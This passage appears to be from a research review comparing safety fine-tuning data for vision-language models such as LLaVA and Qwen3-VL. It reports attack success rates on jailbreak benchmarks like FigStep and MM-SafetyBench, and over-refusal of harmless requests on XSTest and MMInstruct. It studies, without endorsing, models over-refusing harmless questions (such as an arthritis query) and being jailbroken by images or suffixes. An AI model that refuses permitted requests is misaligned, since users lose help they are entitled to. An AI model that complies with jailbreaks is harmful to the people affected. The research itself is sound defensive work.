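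Zong and colleagues discuss this experiment only in terms of text prompts, but another of their runs provides some evidence about images. They tuned a model on 500 safety samples, leaving out everything related to privacy. The model still refused all the privacy-related harmful images in the VLGuard test set, so 500 samples were enough for at least that category.

More safety data did not cause the severe over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues had found. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 77.2% of the safe XSTest questions, although safety examples made up about three times as large a share of the training data as in the text-only run. One likely reason is that Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, had already learned to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones. The two groups also used different versions of XSTest, so their results are only roughly comparable.

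No equivalent curve exists for mixing, which was tested only with 0.3% safety data on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.1% on MiniGPT-v2. After mixing, MiniGPT-v2 still answered more of the requests about VLGuard's harmful images than LLaVA-1.5 did. The lower fraction could explain that difference, but so could the model, its training data or its use of LoRA. The post-hoc experiment doesn't show the effect of fractions this low, because even its smallest amount of safety data made up 2% of the training data, more than six times the fraction in LLaVA-1.5's mixed run.

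### Adding refusals of harmless questions

Only one experiment covered here varies the amount of safety data mixed into the tuning data of a vision-language model, and it used an unusual kind of safety example. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, suspected that visual instruction tuning leaves a model's knowledge of harm intact but biases it toward complying. If so, training on any refusals might correct the bias, even refusals of harmless questions.

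The researchers took 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a dataset of questions and answers about biomedical images. From each they kept one harmless question and replaced its answer with a one-sentence refusal. They left off the final period and the marker that ends an answer, so the model would learn to begin with a refusal but could go on to give a reason. For post-hoc tuning, they added 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training set.

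They later mixed refusals of the same kind into visual instruction tuning, in amounts equal to 2% and 5% of the original dataset. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lower is better in the three ASR columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Run | Refusals | Safety fraction | MM-SafetyBench (%) | FigStep (%) | XSTest, unsafe questions (%) | XSTest, safe questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
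| No safety data | 0 | 0% | 96.4 | 100.0 | 24.5 | 92.0 |
| Post-hoc | 2,000 | 28.6% | 5.6 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 90.4 |
| Mixed, smaller amount | about 13,000 | 2.0% | 58.9 | 99.4 | 23.0 | 89.2 |
| Mixed, larger amount | about 33,000 | 4.8% | 60.1 | 99.8 | 27.0 | 91.2 |

Post-hoc tuning on these examples almost eliminated harmful answers on both image tests. It also reduced ASR to below 4% on both tests for LLaVA-1.5-13B and two other vision-language models. Wang and colleagues point out that random refusal can't explain these results. If a model had learned to refuse 28.6% of requests at random, it would still have answered about 70% of the harmful ones, and its scores on ordinary visual questions would have dropped by 15% to 20%. Those scores barely changed for LLaVA-1.5, so the model must have used some existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

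This ability helped much less with text. Post-hoc tuning reduced the attack success rate on the unsafe XSTest questions from 24.5% to 18.0%, while VLGuard reduced it to 3.5% in the same setup.

To find out how many refusals the post-hoc run needed, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B five times, each time with 5,000 ordinary examples and a larger number of refusals. Results improved on MM-SafetyBench at lower fractions of refusals than on FigStep, and training data with 28.6% refusals was enough for both. Refusals made from LLaVA's own training questions worked less well and cut accuracy on a science question test by about 15%.

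Mixing failed almost completely on FigStep, even though the larger mixed run contained more than 16 times as many refusals as the post-hoc run. Post-hoc tuning went through its data three times, but even counting each pass, the mixed run had more than five times as many refusals. The number of refusals therefore can't explain why post-hoc tuning worked and mixing didn't.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the fraction of safety data in the mixed runs was too low, but raising it from 2.0% to 4.8% brought no improvement on either image test. A threshold could lie between 4.8% and 28.6%, but they did no mixed runs in that range.

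The procedures also differed in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the result. The mixed runs updated all the language model's weights, while the post-hoc runs used LoRA with a learning rate ten times as high. The post-hoc model was also trained on refusals last, after it had learned to follow visual instructions.

Alternatively, the mixed models may have learned to refuse only biomedical questions. Every refusal in the training data concerned a biomedical image, so a model could fit the data by refusing biomedical questions and answering all others. Thousands of update steps would give it ample time to learn this distinction, while a post-hoc run of about 160 steps might produce a less selective tendency to refuse. Testing the mixed models on new biomedical questions would help to check this, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

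### Why 0.3% worked and 5% failed

The mixed runs by Zong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues were very similar apart from the safety data. Both groups trained LLaVA-1.5-7B from Vicuna with the usual settings and one pass over the data. The attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep was zero with 2,000 VLGuard refusals and 99.8% with about 33,000 refusals of harmless questions. Lee and colleagues also measured zero on FigStep after mixing VLGuard into another model's training, so its success at this low fraction was not due to chance.

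The most likely explanation is that VLGuard contains harmful requests and the other data do not. If so, a small number of examples can be enough when they have the right content. This is an inference, because no one has compared the two kinds of example at the same fraction in a mixed run.

One reason to expect such an effect is that training moves the model's probability of refusing a certain kind of request toward the share of such requests that have refusals in the data. The 665,000 ordinary examples contain very few harmful requests, so once a developer adds VLGuard, most of the harmful requests about pictures have refusals, even though refusals make up only 0.3% of the whole run.

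When the safety examples are refusals of harmless questions, the model never sees a harmful request refused. It can become more likely to refuse harmful requests only if a general tendency to refuse carries over to them. The strength of that tendency would depend on the overall ratio of refusals to ordinary answers, which was eight times as high in the post-hoc run (2 to 5) as in the larger mixed run (1 to 20). If this explanation is right, the safety fraction matters a great deal when the refused questions are harmless and much less when they are harmful.

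The text-only results are consistent with this. Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had no previous safety training, and found that the model's responses began to get less harmful when refusals of mostly harmful requests made up only 0.5% of the mixed training data.

The two sets of refusals also differ in length and content. VLGuard's average about 68 words and explain what is wrong with the request, while Wang and colleagues used a single nine-word sentence. Length is unlikely to be the cause. If the mixed runs used that same sentence, the larger run contained about twice as many words of refusal as VLGuard does. In post-hoc runs, replacing VLGuard's explanations with a single sentence also hardly changed the results on the image tests.

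The images could matter more. VLGuard uses photographs, memes and advertisements, which often contain text, as FigStep's pictures do. Biomedical images are much less like the test material. Many of the VLGuard pictures that appear with refusals also appear with helpful answers, which might discourage a model from relying on the picture alone.

To separate these causes, researchers could add 2,000 refusals of harmful questions to the training data for one run and 2,000 refusals of harmless questions to the data for another, with the same pictures and the same refusal sentence. They could then repeat both runs with refusals making up between, say, 0.03% and 5% of the data, which would also show how few examples are enough when they are mixed in during tuning. Wang and colleagues report that one run of visual instruction tuning took about 18 hours on eight H20 processors, so the first two runs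 would take less than two days.

### Smaller amounts on newer models

Some of the smallest effective amounts of safety data come from experiments on newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* studies requests to locate something in a picture, which the model answers with coordinates. The researchers tuned two finished models, Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B, on at most a few hundred refusals, along with benign requests on similar topics and 1,548 ordinary localization examples.

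Qwen3-VL was trained with two styles of refusal, plain text and text with meaningless placeholder coordinates added so that software expecting coordinates would still work. The VisionReasoner row applies to both styles.

| Run | Refusals | All examples | Safety fraction | Approximate steps | Average refusals per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, plain refusals | 120 | 3,068 | 3.9% | 1,150 | 0.3 |
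| Qwen3-VL, placeholder refusals | 300 | 3,248 | 9.2% | 1,220 | 0.7 |
| VisionReasoner | 240 | 3,988 | 6.0% | 1,500 | 0.5 |

These runs used batches of eight examples and made three passes over the data, so they took many more steps than the full-size post-hoc run on LLaVA-1.5, despite using about half as many examples. They averaged close to the 0.4 refusals per batch of LLaVA-1.5's mixed run, but each refusal was one of eight examples instead of one of 128. Comparing runs by steps or by refusals per batch can therefore be as misleading as comparing them by number of examples.

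Qwen3-VL trained with 120 refusals refused 92.8% of localization requests that relied on social stereotypes, up from 15.0%. On requests that would lead a robot to cause harm, a subject absent from the training data, refusal rose from 4.9% to 68.9% with 120 refusals and reached 89.6% in the run with 300. The larger number may have helped, but that run also used the other style of refusal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity.

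When the researchers kept only the 50 refusals about stereotypes and the matching benign data, Qwen3-VL still refused 90.7% of the stereotype requests. Another run kept only 20 refusals, all in reply to ordinary questions about pictures. These strengthened the model's existing tendency to refuse but did not extend it to a different kind of output. Refusal of directly harmful questions rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, while refusal of the same requests in localization form fell from 9.7% to 1.8%.

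Two further runs show that the safety fraction can be a poor predictor of over-refusal. Both used the original 120 refusals. In one, the researchers removed the benign requests, which raised the fraction to 7.2%, and the model refused 91.3% of harmless MOSSBench requests. In the other, they removed the ordinary localization examples, which raised the fraction to 7.9%, and the model refused only 26.3%. Since the refusals were identical and the fractions nearly so, the difference must have come from the rest of the data.

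These results are for safety tuning done after visual instruction tuning, on models that already refused many harmful questions. They don't show that 120 examples would be enough for LLaVA-1.5, or when safety examples are mixed into visual instruction tuning.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Extra safety data helps only if it teaches the model to refuse. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a case where adding it reduced safety. They fine-tuned three text-only chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per run. The safety examples came from BeaverTails and Aegis, two public collections of prompts and responses for safety research.

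The table gives the average ASR over the seven tasks and three tests of harmful requests. For the third row, the researchers used software to keep only refusals of harmful requests from BeaverTails, then sampled evenly across types of harm. DataRx is their own selection method.

| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
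| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals only | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled ASR for Llama-3, while the same proportion of random Aegis examples cut it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy data. For example, one BeaverTails prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the response goes along with the idea, which teaches the model to comply. Keeping only refusals prevented most of the increase in ASR, although Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 were still slightly less safe than with no safety data at all.

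DataRx also selects examples based on how the model already responds. For each harmful request, it compares the model's internal activations for the dataset's refusal with those for the model's own answer. It keeps the examples where the dataset's response is much closer to a typical refusal than the model's own answer is. These are mostly requests that the model would otherwise answer, so training on them corrects existing weaknesses.

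Zhang and colleagues then varied the proportion of safety data while training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Adding more randomly selected BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data reduced ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the examples covered too narrow a range of harms. Over-refusal generally increased as ASR fell.

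These models had no vision component and were trained on narrow tasks instead of general instructions. VLGuard should be less prone to the same problem, because GPT-4V wrote its responses to harmful requests specifically as refusals. But VLGuard has only 2,000 refusals, so developers who want more must find or write others. They should check that the new examples are refusals before adding them in bulk.

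## Experiments that change what the safety examples contain

Much of VLGuard's content is unnecessary for post-hoc tuning. Models tuned without its explanations, or without its contrasting harmless questions, still refused nearly all the harmful requests in the standard image tests. The format of the examples seems to matter more. In one study, refusals of text-only requests barely carried over to requests with pictures, and in another, refusals of ordinary questions did not carry over to requests for coordinates.

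### Taking VLGuard apart

Wang and colleagues changed one feature of VLGuard at a time. They tuned four finished models with LoRA: LLaVA-1.5 in both sizes, and two versions of its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, which use Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as their language models. Each run also included 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. There were five altered versions of the safety data:

- Split conversations: this version separates the harmless and harmful questions about each safe picture, so the model no longer sees the contrast within one example.
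- Refusals only: this version drops the harmless questions and their answers.
- Swapped pictures: random pictures from LLaVA's training data replace the originals.
- Bare apology: one fixed sentence replaces every refusal.
- Irrelevant reasons: each refusal begins with a stock phrase about the model's programming and gives a reason that has nothing to do with the request.

The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better. The first column of figures shows the highest rate for any of the four models on FigStep or MM-SafetyBench. The other columns show results on the unsafe XSTest questions, which are text-only.

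| Safety data | Worst image result (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, text (%) | LLaVA-1.5-13B, text (%) | LLaVA-NeXT Mistral, text (%) | LLaVA-NeXT Llama-3, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 41.5 | 16.5 |
| VLGuard, unchanged | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Split conversations | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| Refusals only | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Swapped pictures | 38.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
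| Bare apology | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Irrelevant reasons | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

Models trained on the altered versions answered fewer than 3% of requests in 39 of 40 image-test results. The exception was LLaVA-NeXT with Llama-3, which still answered 38.4% of FigStep requests after training with swapped pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pictures, the explanations and the contrast between questions all contribute little.

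The evidence on explanations and contrast is fairly convincing, but the pictures may matter more than it suggests. After tuning on VLGuard with swapped pictures, all four models answered more of the unsafe text questions than after tuning on the unchanged dataset, and the Llama-3 model did no better than before tuning. This may be because the swap changes what many of the examples mean. For example, an instruction to follow the medical advice in a picture deserves a refusal when the picture shows a quack remedy, but once a random photograph replaces it, the instruction makes no sense and the refusal no longer illustrates a harm.

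The image tests also can't rank the versions, because nearly all the scores are close to zero. About 2,000 refusals, each repeated three times, may be so many that even poor examples work. Rerunning the comparison with 100 or 200 refusals could show whether better content lets a developer use fewer examples.

### Refusals of harmless questions

In Wang and colleagues' post-hoc runs, training on refusals of harmless biomedical questions nearly eliminated harmful answers on the image tests. They conclude that visual instruction tuning masks a model's ability to refuse with a bias toward compliance, rather than erasing it. They argue mainly that random refusal can't explain the result, so the model must have been able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (see the previous section).

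LLaVA-1.5-7B gave reasons for refusing that were not in its training data, which seems to support this. For example, when a prompt asked for steps to create the product named in a picture, which was chemical weapons, the model refused and added that developing such weapons is illegal and immoral.

However, the model also gave reasons when it refused innocuous requests. One FigStep picture contains a request for a list of signs of arthritis, which the test counts as harmful because it seeks medical advice. The model refused on the grounds that it was not supposed to generate inaccurate or misleading information. Since it can produce a reason after any refusal, the reasons are weak evidence that it recognized a harm.

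The arthritis refusal also points to a gap in the main argument, which rules out random refusal but not refusal based on a prompt's format. FigStep uses the same written instruction with every picture, and only the text in the picture changes. A model that had learned to refuse unfamiliar kinds of prompts could score near zero even if its refusals didn't depend on what was requested. It could also keep its scores on ordinary visual questions if those questions were similar enough to the 5,000 ordinary examples in its training data.

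Some evidence supports this explanation. The tuned 7B model refused only 0.1% of harmless prompts from LLaVA's own training set, but 11.6% of those from MMInstruct, a separate dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the biomedical data contain many requests to describe an image, which made the model refuse similar requests elsewhere. The model still answered 90.4% of the safe XSTest questions, so it did not refuse everything unfamiliar, but those questions have no pictures. A more direct test would use FigStep-style pictures containing plainly harmless requests, such as one for the steps for baking bread, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

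The results on text are harder to reconcile with the idea that refusal is only hidden. The biomedical refusals lowered ASR on the unsafe XSTest questions by 6 to 7 percentage points for three models. For the fourth, Yi-VL-6B, ASR fell from 58.5% to 33.0%, but VLGuard brought it down to 7.0%. Wang and colleagues explain that their examples contain no knowledge about safety. But if the model already has that knowledge and only a compliance bias suppresses it, correcting the bias should be enough to restore refusal.

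Correcting the bias should at least restore the original chat model's refusal rate. Zong and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B answered 9.5% of these questions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 18.0% after training on the biomedical refusals. Those refusals all came with pictures, so they may have corrected the bias only for prompts with pictures. Or visual instruction tuning may have erased part of the model's ability to refuse text-only prompts. Training on refusals of harmless text-only questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

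### Threatening pictures without refusals

Tuning may lower ASR even when the data contains no refusals. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used abstracts of AI safety papers to generate 700 ominous pictures of things such as warning signs and surveillance cameras. They wrote 4,200 neutral questions about the pictures, such as what a picture shows, and had GPT-4o-mini answer factually. They then tuned finished models on these examples for five passes.

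The average attack success rate on FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and SPA-VL fell from 68.7% to 23.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 38.8% to 14.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. VLGuard's averages in the same tests were similar, at 24.0% and 14.4%. Yang and colleagues propose that exposure to threatening pictures lowers the rate by giving the model a more cautious persona.

Yang and colleagues report no control run with harmless pictures, so the threatening content may not be the cause. Training on thousands of factual descriptions could make a model more likely to describe a picture than to follow harmful instructions in it, and a judge would probably score a description as safe. In another comparison, they had four different language models write the prompts for the pictures and the answers about them. Depending on which model wrote the data, the attack success rate of FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranged from 12.0%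 to 28.8%, compared with 35.6% before tuning. They attribute the differences to how threatening the pictures were, but the answers also differed.

### Text-only safety data

Refusals of text-only requests would be the easiest to obtain, since large collections already exist. Zong and colleagues tested whether such refusals could replace VLGuard. They tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on Bianchi and colleagues' text-only safety data and the same 5,000 ordinary examples they had used with VLGuard.

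| Attack success rate (%) | No safety data | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, plain requests | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AdvBench, with a jailbreak suffix | 78.3 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| FigStep | 90.4 | 87.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, harmful requests about harmless images | 87.5 | 85.1 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, harmful images | 72.6 | 56.6 | 0.2 |

The text-only data worked well on text, where it did slightly better than VLGuard against the jailbreak suffix, but it barely helped on FigStep. Transfer from pictures to text was much stronger. Every refusal in VLGuard involves a picture, but training on them also made the model refuse harmful text.

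The fourth row is the most surprising. The harm in these requests is in the text, and the model had just learned to refuse harmful text, yet it complied 85.1% of the time when a harmless picture was added.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) cites this experiment as part of a consistent pattern, in which safety training on text or on images does not automatically carry over to the other. But Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, got good transfer from text alone. They used unlearning, which trains a model away from certain outputs. Their method minimizes

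−0.5 × H + R + D

H is the usual training loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. Because H has a minus sign, training raises it. Training lowers R, the loss on a refusal of the same request. D measures how far the model's responses to normal questions have drifted from the original model's. Ordinary refusal tuning has no equivalent of the H term.

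With text-only data, this method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 75.7% to 7.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that combine text and images. On a sample of JailBreakV, a more varied collection of such attacks, ASR fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. These are Llama-Guard scores, and the drops were similarly large when measured by word matching.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that text-only alignment works well enough when the words of a request reveal the harm, and that training on image-text pairs is better when they don't. This fits the FigStep result, since FigStep's written instruction doesn't mention the harmful topic, but it doesn't fit the 85.1% on VLGuard's harmful requests, where the words do reveal the harm.

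The ordinary data may be a better explanation for that figure. In Zong and colleagues' text-only run, all the refusals came without pictures, while most of the ordinary examples had pictures and helpful answers. A model could fit both by answering whenever it sees a picture. Chakraborty and colleagues used text for both the ordinary and the harmful questions, so their training data had no such pattern. They also penalized harmful answers, which could be another reason for the better transfer. Researchers could separate these causes by repeating Zong and colleagues' run with text-only ordinary data, which Zong and colleagues tried only together with VLGuard.

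Chakraborty and colleagues also compared two sets of safety examples with pictures, using ordinary refusal tuning. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 61.1% of the Jailbreak in Pieces prompts after training on FigStep, whose pictures all contain written requests, but only 7.9% after training on JailBreakV, which draws its attacks from eight sources. JailBreakV's greater variety probably explains much of this gap, although FigStep's small size may also contribute. The result makes it more plausible that a model can learn to refuse a particular format without becoming much safer in general.

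### Harms missing from the training data

No dataset can cover every kind of harm, so a developer needs refusals to carry over to new topics. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused privacy-related harmful images after training without any privacy examples.

This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Although the topic was new to the model, the test pictures and requests came from the same sources as the training data, so their style was familiar. The test set also has only 69 harmful images in the personal-data category.

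*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports a harder test of Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers trained one version to refuse only directly harmful requests and another to refuse only requests that rely on stereotypes. They then tested both on requests for coordinates, including some that would lead a robot to cause harm, which neither version had seen in training. The table gives refusal rates, so higher is safer.

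| Training refusals | Direct harm (%) | Stereotypes (%) | Harm by a robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 15.0 | 4.9 |
| Direct harm only (70) | 93.5 | 73.4 | 82.9 |
| Stereotypes only (50) | 78.5 | 90.7 | 25.6 |
| Both (120) | 96.5 | 92.8 | 68.9 |

Training the model to refuse direct harm carried over well to stereotypes and robot requests. Training it to refuse stereotypes carried over to direct harm but much less to robot requests, perhaps because choosing a person by appearance has little in common with causing an accident. Even with both kinds of training data, the model refused only 59.0% of robot requests that would damage the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property, compared with 97.2% of those that would hurt a person.

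Adding the stereotype refusals to the direct-harm ones lowered the refusal rate on robot requests from 82.9% to 68.9%. The drop could be partly noise, because there are only 164 of these requests and the paper reports only one run per mixture. Still, it suggests that developers should not assume adding a topic will improve refusal on all the others.

### Refusals in one answer format

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* also tested whether refusals carry over from one kind of answer to another. Each harmful request had two forms, one asking for a text answer and the other for the coordinates of a box around an object. Before tuning, the model refused far more often when the request asked for text.

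The next table again shows refusal rates. "Text" and "box" refer to the kind of answer requested.

| Refusals in training | Direct harm, text / box (%) | Stereotypes, text / box (%) | Harm by a robot, text / box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 / 9.7 | 88.8 / 15.0 | 45.7 / 4.9 |
| 20, text requests only | 86.5 / 1.8 | 88.3 / 0.0 | 63.4 / 3.0 |
| 100, box requests only | 95.6 / 94.2 | 96.3 / 91.7 | 84.8 / 71.3 |
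| 300, box requests only, with placeholder coordinates | 86.8 / 98.6 | 91.7 / 92.4 | 88.4 / 89.6 |

After training on refusals of text requests, the model refused 0% to 3% of box requests, fewer than before tuning. Training on refusals of box requests increased refusals of both text and box requests.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the text-only run had 20 refusals, all about direct harm, while the box-only run had 100 that also covered stereotypes. The researchers point out that 20 refusals were enough to increase refusal of text requests, so the small number can't fully explain the failure on boxes. That is reasonable, but the model already refused most harmful text requests, so it needed to improve much less on text than on boxes. A run with 100 refusals of text requests, covering both topics, would settle whether the smaller, narrower set explains the failure.

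The ordinary data probably contributed here too. The text-only run kept the ordinary localization examples, which were all answered with coordinates, but included no refusals of localization requests. The model could therefore learn to give a box whenever asked for one, much as LLaVA could learn to answer whenever there is a picture.

This doesn't happen with every format that lacks refusals. The run with 300 refusals included 1,000 harmless text requests with helpful answers and no refusals of text requests, yet refusal of harmful text requests still rose. The helpful answers came from Qwen3-VL itself, so training on them may have changed its behavior very little. The harmless text requests probably also helped reduce unnecessary refusals. The box-only run with 100 refusals included no such requests, and its model refused 55.0% of harmless MOSSBench requests, compared with 27.0% for the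 run with 300 refusals.

### Choosing data for each method

For post-hoc tuning, these experiments suggest spending less effort on detailed explanations and more on covering the formats users will encounter. If a model accepts text, pictures and requests for coordinates, its safety data should include refusals in all three. The benign data should cover the same formats, so that the model can't use the format alone to decide whether to refuse. Harmful requests are still worth including, because training on refusals of harmless ones improved safety on text much less.

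These findings may not apply to mixed tuning, because all of the experiments above used post-hoc tuning. Content probably matters more in mixed tuning, since the biomedical refusals failed on FigStep there and VLGuard succeeded. A developer who mixes in safety data should therefore keep the harmful requests, and shouldn't assume that swapped pictures or one-sentence refusals would work as well.

Covering several formats could also matter more in mixed tuning. A few thousand refusals in a single format would have to offset far more ordinary examples than in a post-hoc run, and those examples would train the model to always answer prompts in the other formats.

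## Tests of refusals to harmless requests

Over-refusal is the most consistent drawback of safety tuning. Models tuned on VLGuard alone refuse roughly 40% to 60% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Adding a few thousand benign examples restores many of the answers but also leads to a few more answers to harmful requests. The content of the benign examples matters as well as their number, because a model can answer ordinary questions and still refuse harmless ones about sensitive subjects. This may be why mixed tuning has only a small advantage, even though it includes hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples.

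### Tuning on safety data alone

Zong and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, then on VLGuard plus 5,000 benign examples, which came either from LLaVA's own training set or from Alpaca's text-only instructions.

| Training data | XSTest, safe questions answered (%) | XSTest, unsafe questions answered (%) | VLGuard, harmful requests about harmless images answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
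| No safety tuning | 91.2 | 26.5 | 87.5 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| VLGuard and LLaVA examples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard and Alpaca examples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 1.2 |

The LLaVA examples led the model to answer 98 safe questions it had refused, but also 12 unsafe ones. Alpaca examples worked about as well, so a developer without access to a model's original training data can use a public substitute. However, XSTest contains only text, so it may overstate how well a text-only remedy works.

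Zong and colleagues describe these as LoRA runs, but the scores in the third row match those of their fully trained model. Their LoRA model with LLaVA examples answered 77.2% of the safe questions, so benign data helps a lot either way.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in four models, which had answered 90% to 95% of the safe questions before tuning.

| Model | Safe questions answered, VLGuard alone (%) | Safe questions answered, benign data added (%) | Unsafe questions answered, VLGuard alone (%) | Unsafe questions answered, benign data added (%) |
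|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0 | 77.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6 | 77.6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 43.2 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama-3 | 60.4 | 82.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral regained the most safe answers but also lost the most safety, so it is unclear whether benign data make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just less likely to refuse.

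Signal detection theory, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies to refusal, separates the two. The standard measure of how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unsafe questions the model refuses and F is the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero, however often that is. Applied to Wang and colleagues' XSTest results, the formula gives these values:

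| Model | d′ before tuning | d′, VLGuard alone | d′, benign data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Llama-3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

VLGuard raised d′ in every model, so safety tuning did more than make the models refuse at random. Adding benign data had no consistent effect on d′. These values are rough, because the response to a single unsafe question can shift d′ by about 0.25 when a model refuses nearly all of them. But they suggest that benign data mainly make models less ready to refuse, and that the safety examples improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones.

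VLGuard contains about 1,000 harmless questions with helpful answers, but they do little to prevent over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues removed them and kept the 5,000 LLaVA examples, the share of safe questions answered changed by less than one percentage point in three models and fell by six points in LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral. Replacing VLGuard's explained refusals with a bare apology lowered that share by about six points in two models and made little difference in the others. Explanations may therefore be worth keeping, even though models learn to refuse harmful requests without them.

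### Harmless questions about pictures

XSTest has no pictures, so it can give the wrong impression of how a vision-language model handles harmless requests. Wang and colleagues reported refusals of biomedical questions that show the problem. The table gives the share of harmless requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered. Both tuned versions were also trained on 5,000 LLaVA examples.

| Harmless requests | Before tuning (%) | VLGuard (%) | Biomedical refusals (%) |
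|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, text only | 92.0 | 77.2 | 90.4 |
| LLaVA's training set | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| MMInstruct, questions about pictures | 100.0 | 99.0 | 88.4 |

On XSTest, the biomedical refusals seem to make the model reject almost no additional harmless requests, while VLGuard seems to make it reject many more. On MMInstruct, VLGuard causes fewer rejections than the biomedical refusals. The 13B model behaved the same way, answering 99.2% of the MMInstruct requests after VLGuard and 85.9% after the biomedical refusals.

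Training on each dataset seems to cause refusals of harmless requests that resemble the ones refused in that dataset. VLGuard contains refusals of requests about dangerous subjects, and many of the harmless questions in XSTest sound dangerous. The biomedical set probably contains many refusals of requests to describe an image, and Wang and colleagues call the spread of such refusals their method's main limitation. The benign examples prevented refusals of similar requests, since both versions answered nearly everything drawn from LLaVA's training set.

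*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* tested the effect of attaching a blank image to harmful and harmless requests from OR-Bench, a text-only test of over-refusal. The image clearly shifted the threshold for refusing in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The stricter ones refused many more harmless requests. A good XSTest score is therefore weak evidence about how a model will treat the same questions once a user adds a picture, since the model could refuse either more often or less often than the score suggests.

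Tests with pictures remain less common. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) describes over-refusal of image requests as largely overlooked compared with failures to refuse harmful ones. It also points out that a model asked to describe a picture with some unsafe content can describe the harmless parts and leave out the rest, rather than refuse or answer in full. A test that counts only refusals does not distinguish such a partial answer from a full one.

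### How much benign data to add

Zong et al. and Wang et al. both used 2.5 ordinary examples for each VLGuard refusal, and neither reports trying other amounts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) examined the trade-off more closely, but in text-only models. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, they tuned two Llama chat models with and without an equal amount of benign data.

For the safety examples, the researchers took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and had each model answer every request 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The researchers kept the requests that produced both harmful and safe answers, about 2,400 per model, and paired each with one of the model's own safe answers. They then trained on either the half that most often produced harmful answers or a random half.

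The benign examples were harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framings, paired with helpful answers from the model itself. In the runs that included them, safety and benign examples alternated one for one. Lower is better throughout the table.

| Run | WildJailbreak ASR, 8B / 3B (%) | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused, 8B / 3B (%) | Plain harmless prompts refused, 8B / 3B (%) |
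|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Hardest half, safety data only | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
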